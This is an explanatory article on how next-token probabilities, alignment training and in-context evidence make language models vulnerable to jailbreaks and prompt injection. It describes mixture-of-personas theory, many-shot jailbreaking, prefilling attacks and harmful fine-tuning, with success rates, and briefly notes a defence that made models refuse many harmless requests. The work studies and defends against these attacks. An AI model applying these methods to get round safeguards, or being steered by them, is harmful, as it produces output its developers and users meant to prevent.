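# Why next-token prediction makes language models open to adversarial prompts

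## How does a language model turn a prompt into text?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given all the text before it. It uses these probabilities to pick one piece, adds that piece to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents all run on such models. Developers train the models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, and to follow the instructions of the people they serve rather than those of strangers. An adversarial prompt is input chosen to make a model produce output that its developer or operator meant to prevent. Such prompts can work largely because anyone who writes part of the text influences every probability the model computes from it.

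### From text to scores

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. Because the model chooses a token at each step, the number of possible texts grows quickly with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of only twenty tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*), so no developer could list all the bad ones.

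To score the candidates for the next token, the model passes the whole input through a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer condenses the input into a vector *h*, a list of some thousands of numbers. Each token *v* in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, *u*ᵥ, which training has fixed. The model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sum is the token's raw score, or logit:

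$$z_v = \langle h, u_v \rangle$$

Hydari and Iqbal give a small example of a customer-support agent whose input is the three tokens "refund", "order" and "please". The transformer turns these into the vector *h* = (1.0, 0.5). The token for looking up the order has the vector (2.0, 1.0), which gives it a logit of 2.5, while the token for denying the request has the vector (−1.0, 0.0) and a logit of −1.0. A different prompt would change *h* but not the token vectors. The transformer's attention mechanism mixes information from every earlier position into the last one, so a token anywhere in the input can shift the logit of any candidate for the next token.

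### From scores to probabilities

Logits can be negative and do not add up to one. The softmax function turns them into the next-token distribution, the set of probabilities for every token in the vocabulary:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution when low and flattens it when high. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, since a constant added to every logit cancels. A token whose logit is *g* higher than another's is exp(*g*/*T*) times as probable.

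A simplified model might have just two possible first tokens, "refuse" and "comply". (Real refusals can begin in many ways, but the arithmetic is the same.) If a prompt gives "refuse" a logit 5 higher than "comply", the odds at temperature 1 are e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1, so "refuse" has a probability of 99.3% and "comply" 0.7%. At temperature 2, the probabilities are 92.4% and 7.6%. If someone rewords the prompt and the gap between the logits shrinks, "comply" becomes more likely.

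| Logit of "refuse" minus logit of "comply" | "comply" at T = 0.5 | "comply" at T = 1 | "comply" at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 62.2% |

Each row shows the effect of temperature, and each column shows the effect of the prompt. Temperature moves the two probabilities closer together or further apart, but never changes which token is more likely. In the bottom row, a higher temperature makes compliance less likely. The prompt can change which token is more likely. If it gives the two tokens equal logits, they are equally probable at every temperature, and if it raises the logit for "comply" above the other token's, "comply" becomes more likely.

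Any zeros in the table are due to rounding. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, even one that would be absurd in context, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) attributes the unrealistic continuations in the distribution to this property of softmax. Raising or lowering the temperature does not remove them.

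### From one token to a whole reply

After each choice the model appends the new token to its input and computes a fresh distribution. The probability of a complete reply *y* to an input *x* is the product of the probabilities along the way, a rule known as the chain rule:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Leaving aside rounding inside the computer, a model that samples from its full distribution could produce any text its vocabulary can spell, up to the length limit, because every token has a positive probability and the product of positive numbers is positive. But most such texts will in practice never appear. If a text needs two hundred tokens that each have one chance in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹²⁰⁰. The practical question is how much a prompt can raise such probabilities.

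For security, the total probability of all the replies that would serve the attacker's purpose matters more than the probability of any exact wording. A hundred-token reply in which every token had a 90% chance has a probability of only about 0.00003, but there may be an enormous number of replies that would serve the purpose. The chain rule also makes the end of a reply depend on its beginning, so once "comply" is the first token, the model computes the probabilities of all later tokens given that start.

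### Choosing a token

A separate step, called decoding, chooses the next token from this distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Programs that accept a temperature of 0 usually treat it as greedy decoding, as Hydari and Iqbal note, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. In random sampling, the program draws a token in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one for each token, with each piece as long as its token's probability. The randomness comes from this draw, since the same input always gives the same distribution under fixed computing conditions.

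*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared decoding methods on GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. Sampling at random from the model's full distribution produced incoherent passages. The paper attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable, but with too much probability in total. If the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text is almost certain to contain at least one token from it. That token then becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Always favoring high-probability text produced bland passages that repeated themselves in loops.

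The usual remedy is truncation, which sets the probability of some tokens to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so it keeps more tokens when more continuations are plausible.

Truncation does make some texts impossible. In the two-token example with *p* = 0.95 and a temperature of 1, "refuse" passes the threshold alone, so "comply" drops from 0.7% to zero. But if the program applies a temperature of 2 before truncating, "refuse" has only 92.4%, which is below the threshold, so "comply" stays in with 7.6%. Truncating first would have removed it. Both orders are in use. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) mentions that llama.cpp, a program for running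 models on one's own computer, truncates first by default. For top-k the order makes no difference, because temperature doesn't change the tokens' ranking.

Truncation discards tokens that are improbable in the current context, which an attacker can change, so it is not a safety filter. At a temperature of 1 and *p* = 0.95, "comply" can be sampled again as soon as a prompt brings the gap in logits below about 2.9, and its probability is then around 5%. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson and Koller, 2023) proves that cutting tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution, which the model approximates. This guarantee protects against gibberish but does not exclude dangerous instructions, since they also occur in human writing.

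Some providers no longer let customers change these settings. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support custom temperature or top-p values. It also doesn't support log probabilities, which would show a caller part of the distribution. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. An attacker who reaches such a model through the provider's interface has to use text to change the probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, controls every setting.

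### How training sets the probabilities

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, fits the distribution to an enormous collection of text. At each position in the text, the model computes its next-token distribution, and the training program calculates a loss of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, which raises the probability of that token and lowers the probability of others, and repeats this over many batches of text. The loss is about 0.7 for a token with a probability of one half and 6.9 for one with a probability of one in a thousand, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The model is therefore penalized most for nearly ruling out something people actually wrote. Aboulalaâ stresses that a high probability in the trained model means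 that a text is typical, and that the loss has no term for whether the text is true. The loss also has no term for whether the text is permissible.

Alignment training comes after pretraining and makes wanted responses more likely and unwanted ones less likely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, outlines the sequence OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same next-token loss to a small set of example answers. People then compare pairs of responses, and their choices train a second model to predict which response a person would prefer. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the second model scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses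 more probable. In the two-token example, this stage would create the gap of 5 in favour of "refuse". It works on the same parameters and softmax as pretraining, and it changes the probabilities without adding a separate rule that checks the output.

### What the input contains

In the formulas, *x* stands for everything in the input, which in a deployed assistant includes far more than the user's question. The input begins with a system prompt, the product operator's instructions describing the assistant's job. The conversation so far and the user's latest message follow. Many assistants also search a document collection or the web and add what they find to the input. An agent, a program that lets the model take actions through software tools, adds the result of each action. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a financial assistant whose input contains an instruction to be concise,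 a user's question about a company's income, two documents on the company's quarterly results, the assistant's first answer and a follow-up question. Role tags mark who supplied each part, but the model processes the whole input as one sequence of tokens and computes a single *h* from it.

The operator writes the system prompt and the user writes the message, but a retrieved web page may come from anyone. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 accepts up to a million tokens of input, so text from outsiders can easily be longer than what the operator and the user wrote.

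Input text can greatly change the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, even though the model's parameters stay fixed. Holtzman and colleagues found that when they fed a model repeated phrases, each repetition made the next one more probable. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones, though none had been designed to exploit the model.

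### The vocabulary of attacks

A jailbreak is a user's adversarial prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model follows untrusted text in its input as if it were an instruction from someone with authority. The text may be in a web page or email that the assistant processes for a user who doesn't know the text is there. Vassilev and colleagues define jailbreaks by their aim, which is to get around restrictions on output, and prompt injection by its method, which is to combine untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party. The two can therefore overlap, as when an injected passage causes a jailbreak.

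Attacks also differ in what the attacker can observe. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's weights, the parameters learned in training, and so can compute every logit and how each one changes with the prompt. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces.

To measure how often attacks succeed, researchers need a judge, which is a person, rule or model that decides what counts as success. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) defines the judge as a function that gives each response a harm score between 0 and 1. An attack on a request succeeds if any response it obtains scores above a chosen threshold. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests on which the attack succeeds, and ASR@N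 is the rate when the attacker may make N attempts at each request. One success in N attempts is enough, so the same model under the same attack can have an ASR@1 of 5% and an ASR@100 of 60%. A stricter judge or a higher threshold would lower both figures even if the model stayed the same.

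## How can a prompt make an unlikely output likely?

Ordinary text in a prompt can shift a model's logits towards output that alignment training has made rare. The most developed explanation is that the prompt serves as evidence of what kind of writer produced it. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers, and predicting it well requires inferring from the words so far which kind is writing. If the prompt reads like the work of someone who goes on to write something harmful, harmful text becomes a likely continuation. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this idea in a set of theorems.

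### Two components and their weights

Wolf and colleagues write the model's distribution over whole texts as a weighted sum, or mixture, of two distributions:

$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha) P_+(s)$$

Here *s* is a text, *P*₋ is a badly behaved component and *P*₊ is a well-behaved one. The bad component's weight before any prompt is α, which is tiny in an aligned model. Each component can itself be a blend, for instance of all the rude or all the polite sources in the training data. Researchers often describe the components as personas, meaning kinds of speaker the model can imitate.

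A prompt *s* changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component against the good one become

$$\frac{w_-}{w_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

and the model continues the text as *P*₋ would with probability *w*₋. What counts is how much more probable the prompt is under *P*₋ than under *P*₊. It need not contain a command.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of *P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*) is the evidence in the prompt, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A sentence that is 148 times as probable under the bad component carries 5 nats. Suppose that α is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million, and that every sentence of a prompt carries 5 nats:

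| Sentences in the prompt | Log-odds of the bad component | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −18.4 | 0.000001% |
| 1 | −13.4 | 0.00015% |
| 2 | −8.4 | 0.02% |
| 3 | −3.4 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 5 | 6.6 | 99.9% |

With two-sentence prompts, the bad component produces about one reply in 4,500, so someone who tested only those prompts might reasonably call the model safe. With four sentences, it becomes the more likely source of the reply. If α were a hundred million times smaller, at 10⁻¹⁶, the number of sentences needed would rise only from four to eight.

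### What the theorem proves

To say how badly a model behaves, Wolf and colleagues assume a function *B* that scores any sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some trait, such as politeness. The behaviour expectation is the average score of the model's next sentence after a prompt *s*:

$$B_P(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s)}[B(s')]$$

The theorem assumes that α is greater than zero and that the bad component's behaviour expectation stays at or below some negative number γ after every prompt. It also assumes that *P*₋ is β-distinguishable from *P*₊. This means that in a text sampled from *P*₋, each new sentence adds, on average, more than β nats of evidence for *P*₋ over *P*₊, however long the text already is.

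Theorem 1 then states that for any ε > 0, some prompt brings the behaviour expectation of the whole model below γ + ε, and that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof follows the arithmetic in the table. Texts of *n* sentences sampled from *P*₋ carry more than β*n* nats of evidence for *P*₋ over *P*₊ on average, so at least one of them carries that much. Using that text as the prompt reduces the weight of *P*₊ below *e*^(−β*n*)/α. Because scores lie between −1 and +1, the model's average score differs from the bad component's by at most twice that weight. With α = 10⁻⁸, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.4, so five sentences are enough. Since α appears inside a logarithm, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences.

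### System prompts, conversations and best-of-n selection

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common safeguards. A system prompt that sets a good example is evidence for *P*₊, which an attacker has to outweigh. Under some further assumptions, the extra length that guarantees success is

$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}|s_0| + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s_0|}{\delta}} + 1$$

where |*s*₀| is the length of the system prompt, β′ is an upper limit on the evidence per sentence, σ measures how much the evidence varies and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. In one experiment on Llama 2, Wolf and colleagues estimated β′/β at 1.5 and σ/β at 0.35. With those values and δ = 0.1, a ten-sentence system prompt costs the attacker about twenty more sentences. Longer system prompts therefore help, but only roughly in proportion to their length.

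In a conversation, the model's replies become part of the input. Early replies most likely come from *P*₊, and a refusal is further evidence for *P*₊. An attacker who uses short messages has to outweigh everything the model has written, so the total length needed grows with the length of the replies.

Best-of-n selection means generating *n* replies and using a scoring function to pick the best. If the scoring is perfect, a bad reply gets through only when all *n* replies come from *P*₋, which has probability *w*₋ⁿ. With ten replies, the 83% in the table drops to 15%, but the 99.9% after five sentences drops only to about 99%. In the theorem, best-of-n selection increases the prompt length by (log *n*)/β. Generating a hundred replies to every request would multiply the provider's computing bill by a hundred, but at β = 5 the attacker would need only about one more sentence.

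### The experiment on Llama 2

No one knows how to extract *P*₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues built a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight assistant from Meta, on statements that showed a bad trait, such as a lack of agreeableness. They then sampled texts of increasing length from the copy and fed them to the original.

The gap between the two models is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of nats by which the stand-in's sentences are more probable under the stand-in than under the chat model. In theory, this gap should start near log(1/α), fall by about β with each sentence and level off near zero. Averaged over ten sampled texts, the measured gap fell roughly in a straight line over the first three sentences. A fitted line gave log(1/α)/β = 3, so the bad component should take over after about three sentences. The chat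 model lost its good behaviour at around that length, and a default aligning system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. For the Llama models and traits they studied, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20. The worked example above uses values at the low end of both ranges.

The three sentences come from a curve measured on the same model with the same kind of text, so the experiment shows that two measurements agree, which is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. The format of the text also made a large difference. When line breaks separated the sampled statements, the chat model resisted them so well that Wolf and colleagues used it to represent *P*₊ in another experiment. It failed to resist them when they were separated by role tags, although the theorem treats role tags like any other text.

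Wolf and colleagues also ran the test on a pretrained model without alignment training and estimated a β about five times smaller than the chat model's. They conjecture that alignment training may lower α while raising β, which would make bad behaviour rarer but quicker to bring out. However, the two tests also differed in format, with line breaks for the pretrained model and role tags for the chat model.

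### Are real models mixtures?

Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so the mixture formula assumes very little by itself, and the argument depends on the theorem's other conditions. For example, a model might write each sentence independently of all other text, with a one-in-a-million chance that the sentence is harmful. Every harmful text then has a positive probability, but no prompt can raise it because the model ignores its input. The theorem does not apply to this model because no component of it consistently produces harmful sentences. A positive probability of harmful output therefore makes a model vulnerable only if the model also adapts to its context, as any useful model does.

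Models' internal vectors provide some evidence for two components. Wolf and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of Llama models, and it distinguished statements of good behaviour from statements of bad behaviour with about 95% accuracy, averaged over 100 traits. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested the number of components more directly in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. They collected internal vectors from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model that accepts text and images, as it responded to prompts with different sets of examples, then fitted statistical models with one to four clusters. Two clusters best balanced fit and simplicity, scoring 96,813 on a scale where lower is better, compared with 100,323 for three clusters and 100,988 for one.

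Neither result settles whether a model's output probabilities are a weighted sum of two fixed distributions, because a model can represent good and bad behaviour in separate regions without its probabilities having that form. The clusters may also partly reflect the researchers' choice of harmful and benign examples.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, measured the weight that transformers give to each possible source of a sequence. They trained small transformers on sequences from known sources, such as three differently loaded dice, so that they could calculate the correct Bayesian weights. The networks' internal vectors were close to weighted averages of three fixed vectors, one for each source, and the weights tracked the correct ones as a sequence grew longer. When the researchers overwrote the weights, the predictions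 changed to match. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas. The weight on that persona rose from one third to 0.95, but here they had no correct value to compare it with and did not overwrite the weights.

The same study found that the mixture picture is incomplete. Networks trained on a wide enough variety of tasks could also handle new ones, using a separate set of internal directions nearly perpendicular to the first. Disabling those directions removed 96% of the dice-trained network's gain from context on unfamiliar dice, but only 4% of its gain on its main training dice. A prompt can therefore do more than choose among behaviours left over from training, which gives it more influence than the theorem assumes.

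The requirement that *P*₋ stay bad after every possible prompt is also implausible for real text, since even a hostile forum contains apologies. A weaker assumption is enough for the proof, which uses the bad component's behaviour only after the particular prompt it constructs. A more serious restriction is that the theorem covers only one sentence of output, which is enough for an insult but not for a long set of technical instructions, where every part has to be right. Wolf and colleagues note that one could score paragraphs or whole replies instead, which would change the values of α and β.

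Proving that a prompt exists does not show how hard it is to find, but Wolf and colleagues partly address this question. If the evidence does not vary too much between sentences, most texts sampled from *P*₋ succeed once they are about twice the length given by the theorem, or somewhat longer if the variation is large. An attacker has no direct access to *P*₋, but the stand-in worked even though it was not the true component. The theorem gives sufficient lengths, so shorter prompts may also work, and automated search is one way to find them. The result does not cover a separate filter that blocks a bad reply after the model has written it.

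### Many-shot jailbreaking

If examples of bad behaviour are evidence for a bad component, a long list of them should overcome even a strong prior. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested this on the leading models of the time in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. Each of their prompts began with an invented dialogue in which an assistant complied with many requests that the real model would refuse, and ended with the request being tested. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. In tests of malicious requests, the rate of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

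The effect followed a regular curve. With *n* examples in the prompt, the average negative log-probability of the harmful reply was

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply})] = C n^{-a} + K$$

This is a power law, in which *C* sets the starting level, *a* sets how quickly examples take effect and *K* is a floor. With the invented values *K* = 0, *C* = 10 and *a* = 0.5, one example leaves the reply at 10 nats, a probability of about 0.005%, and a hundred examples bring it to 1 nat, or 37%. Reaching 37% would take 400 examples if *C* were doubled, or 10,000 if *a* were halved instead.

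Ordinary alignment training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, raised *C* but did not lower *a*. Anil and colleagues also trained models to respond harmlessly to attacks with up to ten examples, but this too left the exponent largely unchanged, so longer prompts could still offset the training. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on many tasks and needed fewer examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduces the power law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and describes the examples as showing the "assistant" persona misbehaving.

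Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, from examples. They infer that the attack probably relies on in-context learning, a model's general ability to learn a task from examples in its input. If so, it may be difficult to remove the weakness without damaging that ability.

The mixture account also helps explain why the variety of examples matters. Examples of discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 produce deceptive content, but a mix of every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. A persona that misbehaves on only one subject fits the discrimination examples but not the varied ones, which fit a persona that complies with anything.

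One result from Anil and colleagues fits the account less well. Against prompts with 205 examples, adding demonstrations of refusal lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, as expected if they were a small amount of evidence against a much larger amount. Adding a written warning before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. If the model were simply adding up evidence, a short warning would have to outweigh most of the 205 examples. The model may instead follow the warning as an instruction, which is a different process from inferring a persona. Anil and colleagues did not report attacks adapted to the warning.

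### How quickly does the evidence add up?

The theorem assumes that each sentence contributes at least β nats of evidence on average, so four or five sentences are enough. Many-shot jailbreaking uses hundreds of examples, which suggests that later examples contribute less. Wolf and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, where *n* sentences supply β*n*^(1−η) nats in total, with η between 0 and 1, so the evidence per sentence shrinks as the prompt grows. The total still grows without limit, so a long enough prompt still succeeds, but it may have to be much longer. With α = 10⁻⁸ and β = 5, the bad component reaches even odds after about 4 sentences if η is 0, 14 if it is 0.5 and 184 if it is 0.75.

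Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, arrived at the same form and fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used up to 128 example answers from personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and measured how often the model answered as the persona would. They also added a vector to the model's internal activations, a technique called steering, which their theory treats as a change in the prior. The log-odds of a persona-like answer were then

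$$b + \gamma N^{1-\eta} + a m$$

where *N* is the number of examples, *m* is the strength of the steering, and *b*, γ, η and *a* are fitted constants (γ here has nothing to do with the behaviour score above). Plotted as a probability, this gives an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula predicted how many examples would tip the model into the persona, with a correlation of 0.97. This is a real forecast of the tipping point, which the Llama 2 experiment did not provide. But Bigelow and colleagues considered only two alternatives at a time, persona or no persona, used models of up to nine billion parameters, and fitted averages over many prompts. The formula does not say what any single prompt will do.

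Zhang and colleagues found the same trend in newer commercial models. With twelve harmful text examples, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 47% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 51% on Google's Gemini 3.5. The share of examples that were harmful also mattered. With eight text examples on GPT-5.4, the rate was 12% when a quarter of them were harmful and 36% when all were. They conclude that their Bayesian formula predicts such results, but their data mainly confirm the direction. In its simplest form, the formula adds the same amount to the log-odds with every example. Converted to log-odds, the success rate on GPT-5.4 rose by about 1.2 with the first four examples and by less than 0.8 with the next eight. The conversion is rough because success rates average over requests of unequal difficulty, but it also suggests diminishing returns.

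Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, asked whether a Bayesian formula describes such curves better than others do. For two components, their law gives the probability of the next harmful example after *n* earlier ones as

$$\frac{\alpha\, q_-^{\kappa n+1} + (1-\alpha)\, q_+^{\kappa n+1}}{\alpha\, q_-^{\kappa n} + (1-\alpha)\, q_+^{\kappa n}}$$

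where *q*₋ and *q*₊ are the probabilities that the bad and good components give to one such example, and κ measures how efficiently the model learns from it. Each example thus contributes κ log(*q*₋/*q*₊) nats, which plays the part of β.

On small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian law was the best at extrapolating a whole curve from its first 5%, with an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, it had no clear advantage, with an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law. Arora and colleagues conclude that language models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference, but they do not claim to have proved that the models perform it.

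Arora and colleagues' law can be used to study what alignment training changes. When they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the tuned version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the weight of that behaviour still approached 100%. This agrees with Anil and colleagues, who found that training changed the starting level but not the exponent. Neither study supports the conjecture that training also raises β. In the small artificial models, heavier training changed the prior and also reduced the probabilities that the models gave to examples of the unwanted tasks, so the models lost part of what they had learned about those tasks. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may leave such knowledge in place because it uses so much less computation than pretraining.

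## Why does training a model to refuse leave the refused output within reach?

Alignment training lowers the probability of harmful replies, but it usually leaves the model able to write them. One reason is the form of the training objective. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the replies they want, and many also penalize the model for drifting from the distribution it had before this stage. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that the objective for OpenAI's InstructGPT included such a penalty. If *r* is the reward for a reply *y* to an input *x*, and λ is the strength of the penalty, the best distribution under this objective is

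$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here *P*₀ is the distribution before this stage, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. If a harmful reply earns 5λ less reward than a refusal, it becomes 148 times less likely relative to that refusal, the same factor as a logit gap of 5. No finite reward brings its probability to zero. Two harmful replies with equal rewards also keep the same relative odds, so this training can make harmful replies rare without making them less competent.

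### Refusal in the first few tokens

A model that rarely gives harmful answers can still be likely to give one once its reply opens with compliance. Suppose a model opens with compliance 1% of the time, continues harmfully after 90% of those openings, and never gives a harmful answer after opening with a refusal. By the chain rule, the overall probability of a harmful answer is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%, but given a compliant opening it is 90%. More training might cut the chance of that opening to 0.01%, which would reduce the overall probability to 0.009% but leave the 90% unchanged.

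An attacker who can write the opening of the answer gets the 90% probability directly. Other attackers can look for a prompt that makes the model write the opening itself, or ask many times. Raising the opening's probability from 1% to 50% takes a shift of 4.6 in the log-odds, and raising it from 0.01% to 50% takes only twice that shift.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested whether real models resemble this example. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, which have had no alignment training. They collected harmful answers to 330 harmful requests from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fed each answer to the chat and base versions of each model and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position. The divergence was much higher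 over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the aligned model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

The researchers also ran the test in reverse, making the base models start their replies with a short refusal phrase. This cut the rate of harmful replies from 69% (Llama) and 85% (Gemma) to between 1% and 16%, depending on the model and the phrase. Pretraining had already taught the models how a refusal continues, so alignment training could achieve most of its visible effect by teaching them to begin with one. The Llama chat model did begin 96% of its replies to these requests with one of two stock phrases.

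Fixing the start of a model's answer is called prefilling. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do it, and some providers have offered it as a way to control the format of replies. When Qi and colleagues fixed the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat rose from near zero to 42%. Fixing forty tokens raised it to 57%. The model still did not give a harmful answer in many cases, so its alignment did not depend only on the opening tokens.

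Fine-tuning gave further evidence that the ability had survived. After six training updates on 100 harmful examples, the same chat model's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 88%. So little training could hardly have taught it the content of those answers. The updates changed the probabilities of the first few tokens the most. When Qi and colleagues penalized changes to those probabilities, full fine-tuning on the examples raised the rate to only 4.6%, compared with 89% without the penalty.

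### Why training stops at the opening

In the formula above, a reply that starts to comply and then turns back would earn a high reward and become more likely. Such replies are rare in training, because the model generates the replies that the reward model scores. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal produces almost no compliant openings, so it is rarely trained to recover from them. Qi and colleagues add that the people who write examples for supervised fine-tuning have no natural reason to write a reply that begins a harmful answer and then refuses.

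Refusal training also acts more strongly on the first tokens of a refusal than on later ones, as Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) show in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Under the usual next-token loss, training pushes up the correct token's logit with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.01, the strength is 0.99. If the base model gives each later token a probability of 0.95, the strength there is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove that when the base model is nearly certain of each later token, training leaves the later distributions close to the base model's. The probabilities they measured on two Llama models were closer to one half, so the later tokens still contribute to training.

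### Training models to recover

If refusal fails because models are never trained to stop partway through a harmful answer, training them on examples of stopping should help. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples from harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. Half the time, the model was trained to refuse immediately, and otherwise to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in harmless instructions to keep the model useful.

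| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | ASR before | ASR after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many samples with varied decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The lower two attacks do not set the opening words of the response, so the drop in their success rates supports the idea that shallow refusal contributes to several weaknesses. The model lost little general usefulness, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the optimized text still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests.

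Recovery training also works less well when the harmful text appears later in the reply. Lyu and colleagues placed a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and let the model continue. After further ordinary refusal training, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers in 77–86% of cases, depending on the length of the passage. Recovery training reduced this to 18–34%, compared with 4–21% when the harmful text came at the start. Training on passages at varied positions lowered the rate to 3–6% and worked about as well as recovery training against harmful openings. The model is therefore vulnerable later in a reply as well as at the start, because it tends to continue the most recent text.

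The same difference between refusing and recovering appears when the prompt contains examples of each. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked Vicuna 13B by fixing the first six tokens of its response, and succeeded on 90% of requests. Adding examples of plain refusal to the prompt left the rate at 91%, while adding examples that began to comply and then refused lowered it to 5%. The second kind of example also made most of the models they tested refuse many harmless requests.

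### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why models still produce output they were trained to refuse. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt makes refusing conflict with following instructions and continuing text plausibly, which the model was also trained to do. The second is mismatched generalization, where a request takes a form that the model learned to understand in pretraining but that its safety training did not cover.

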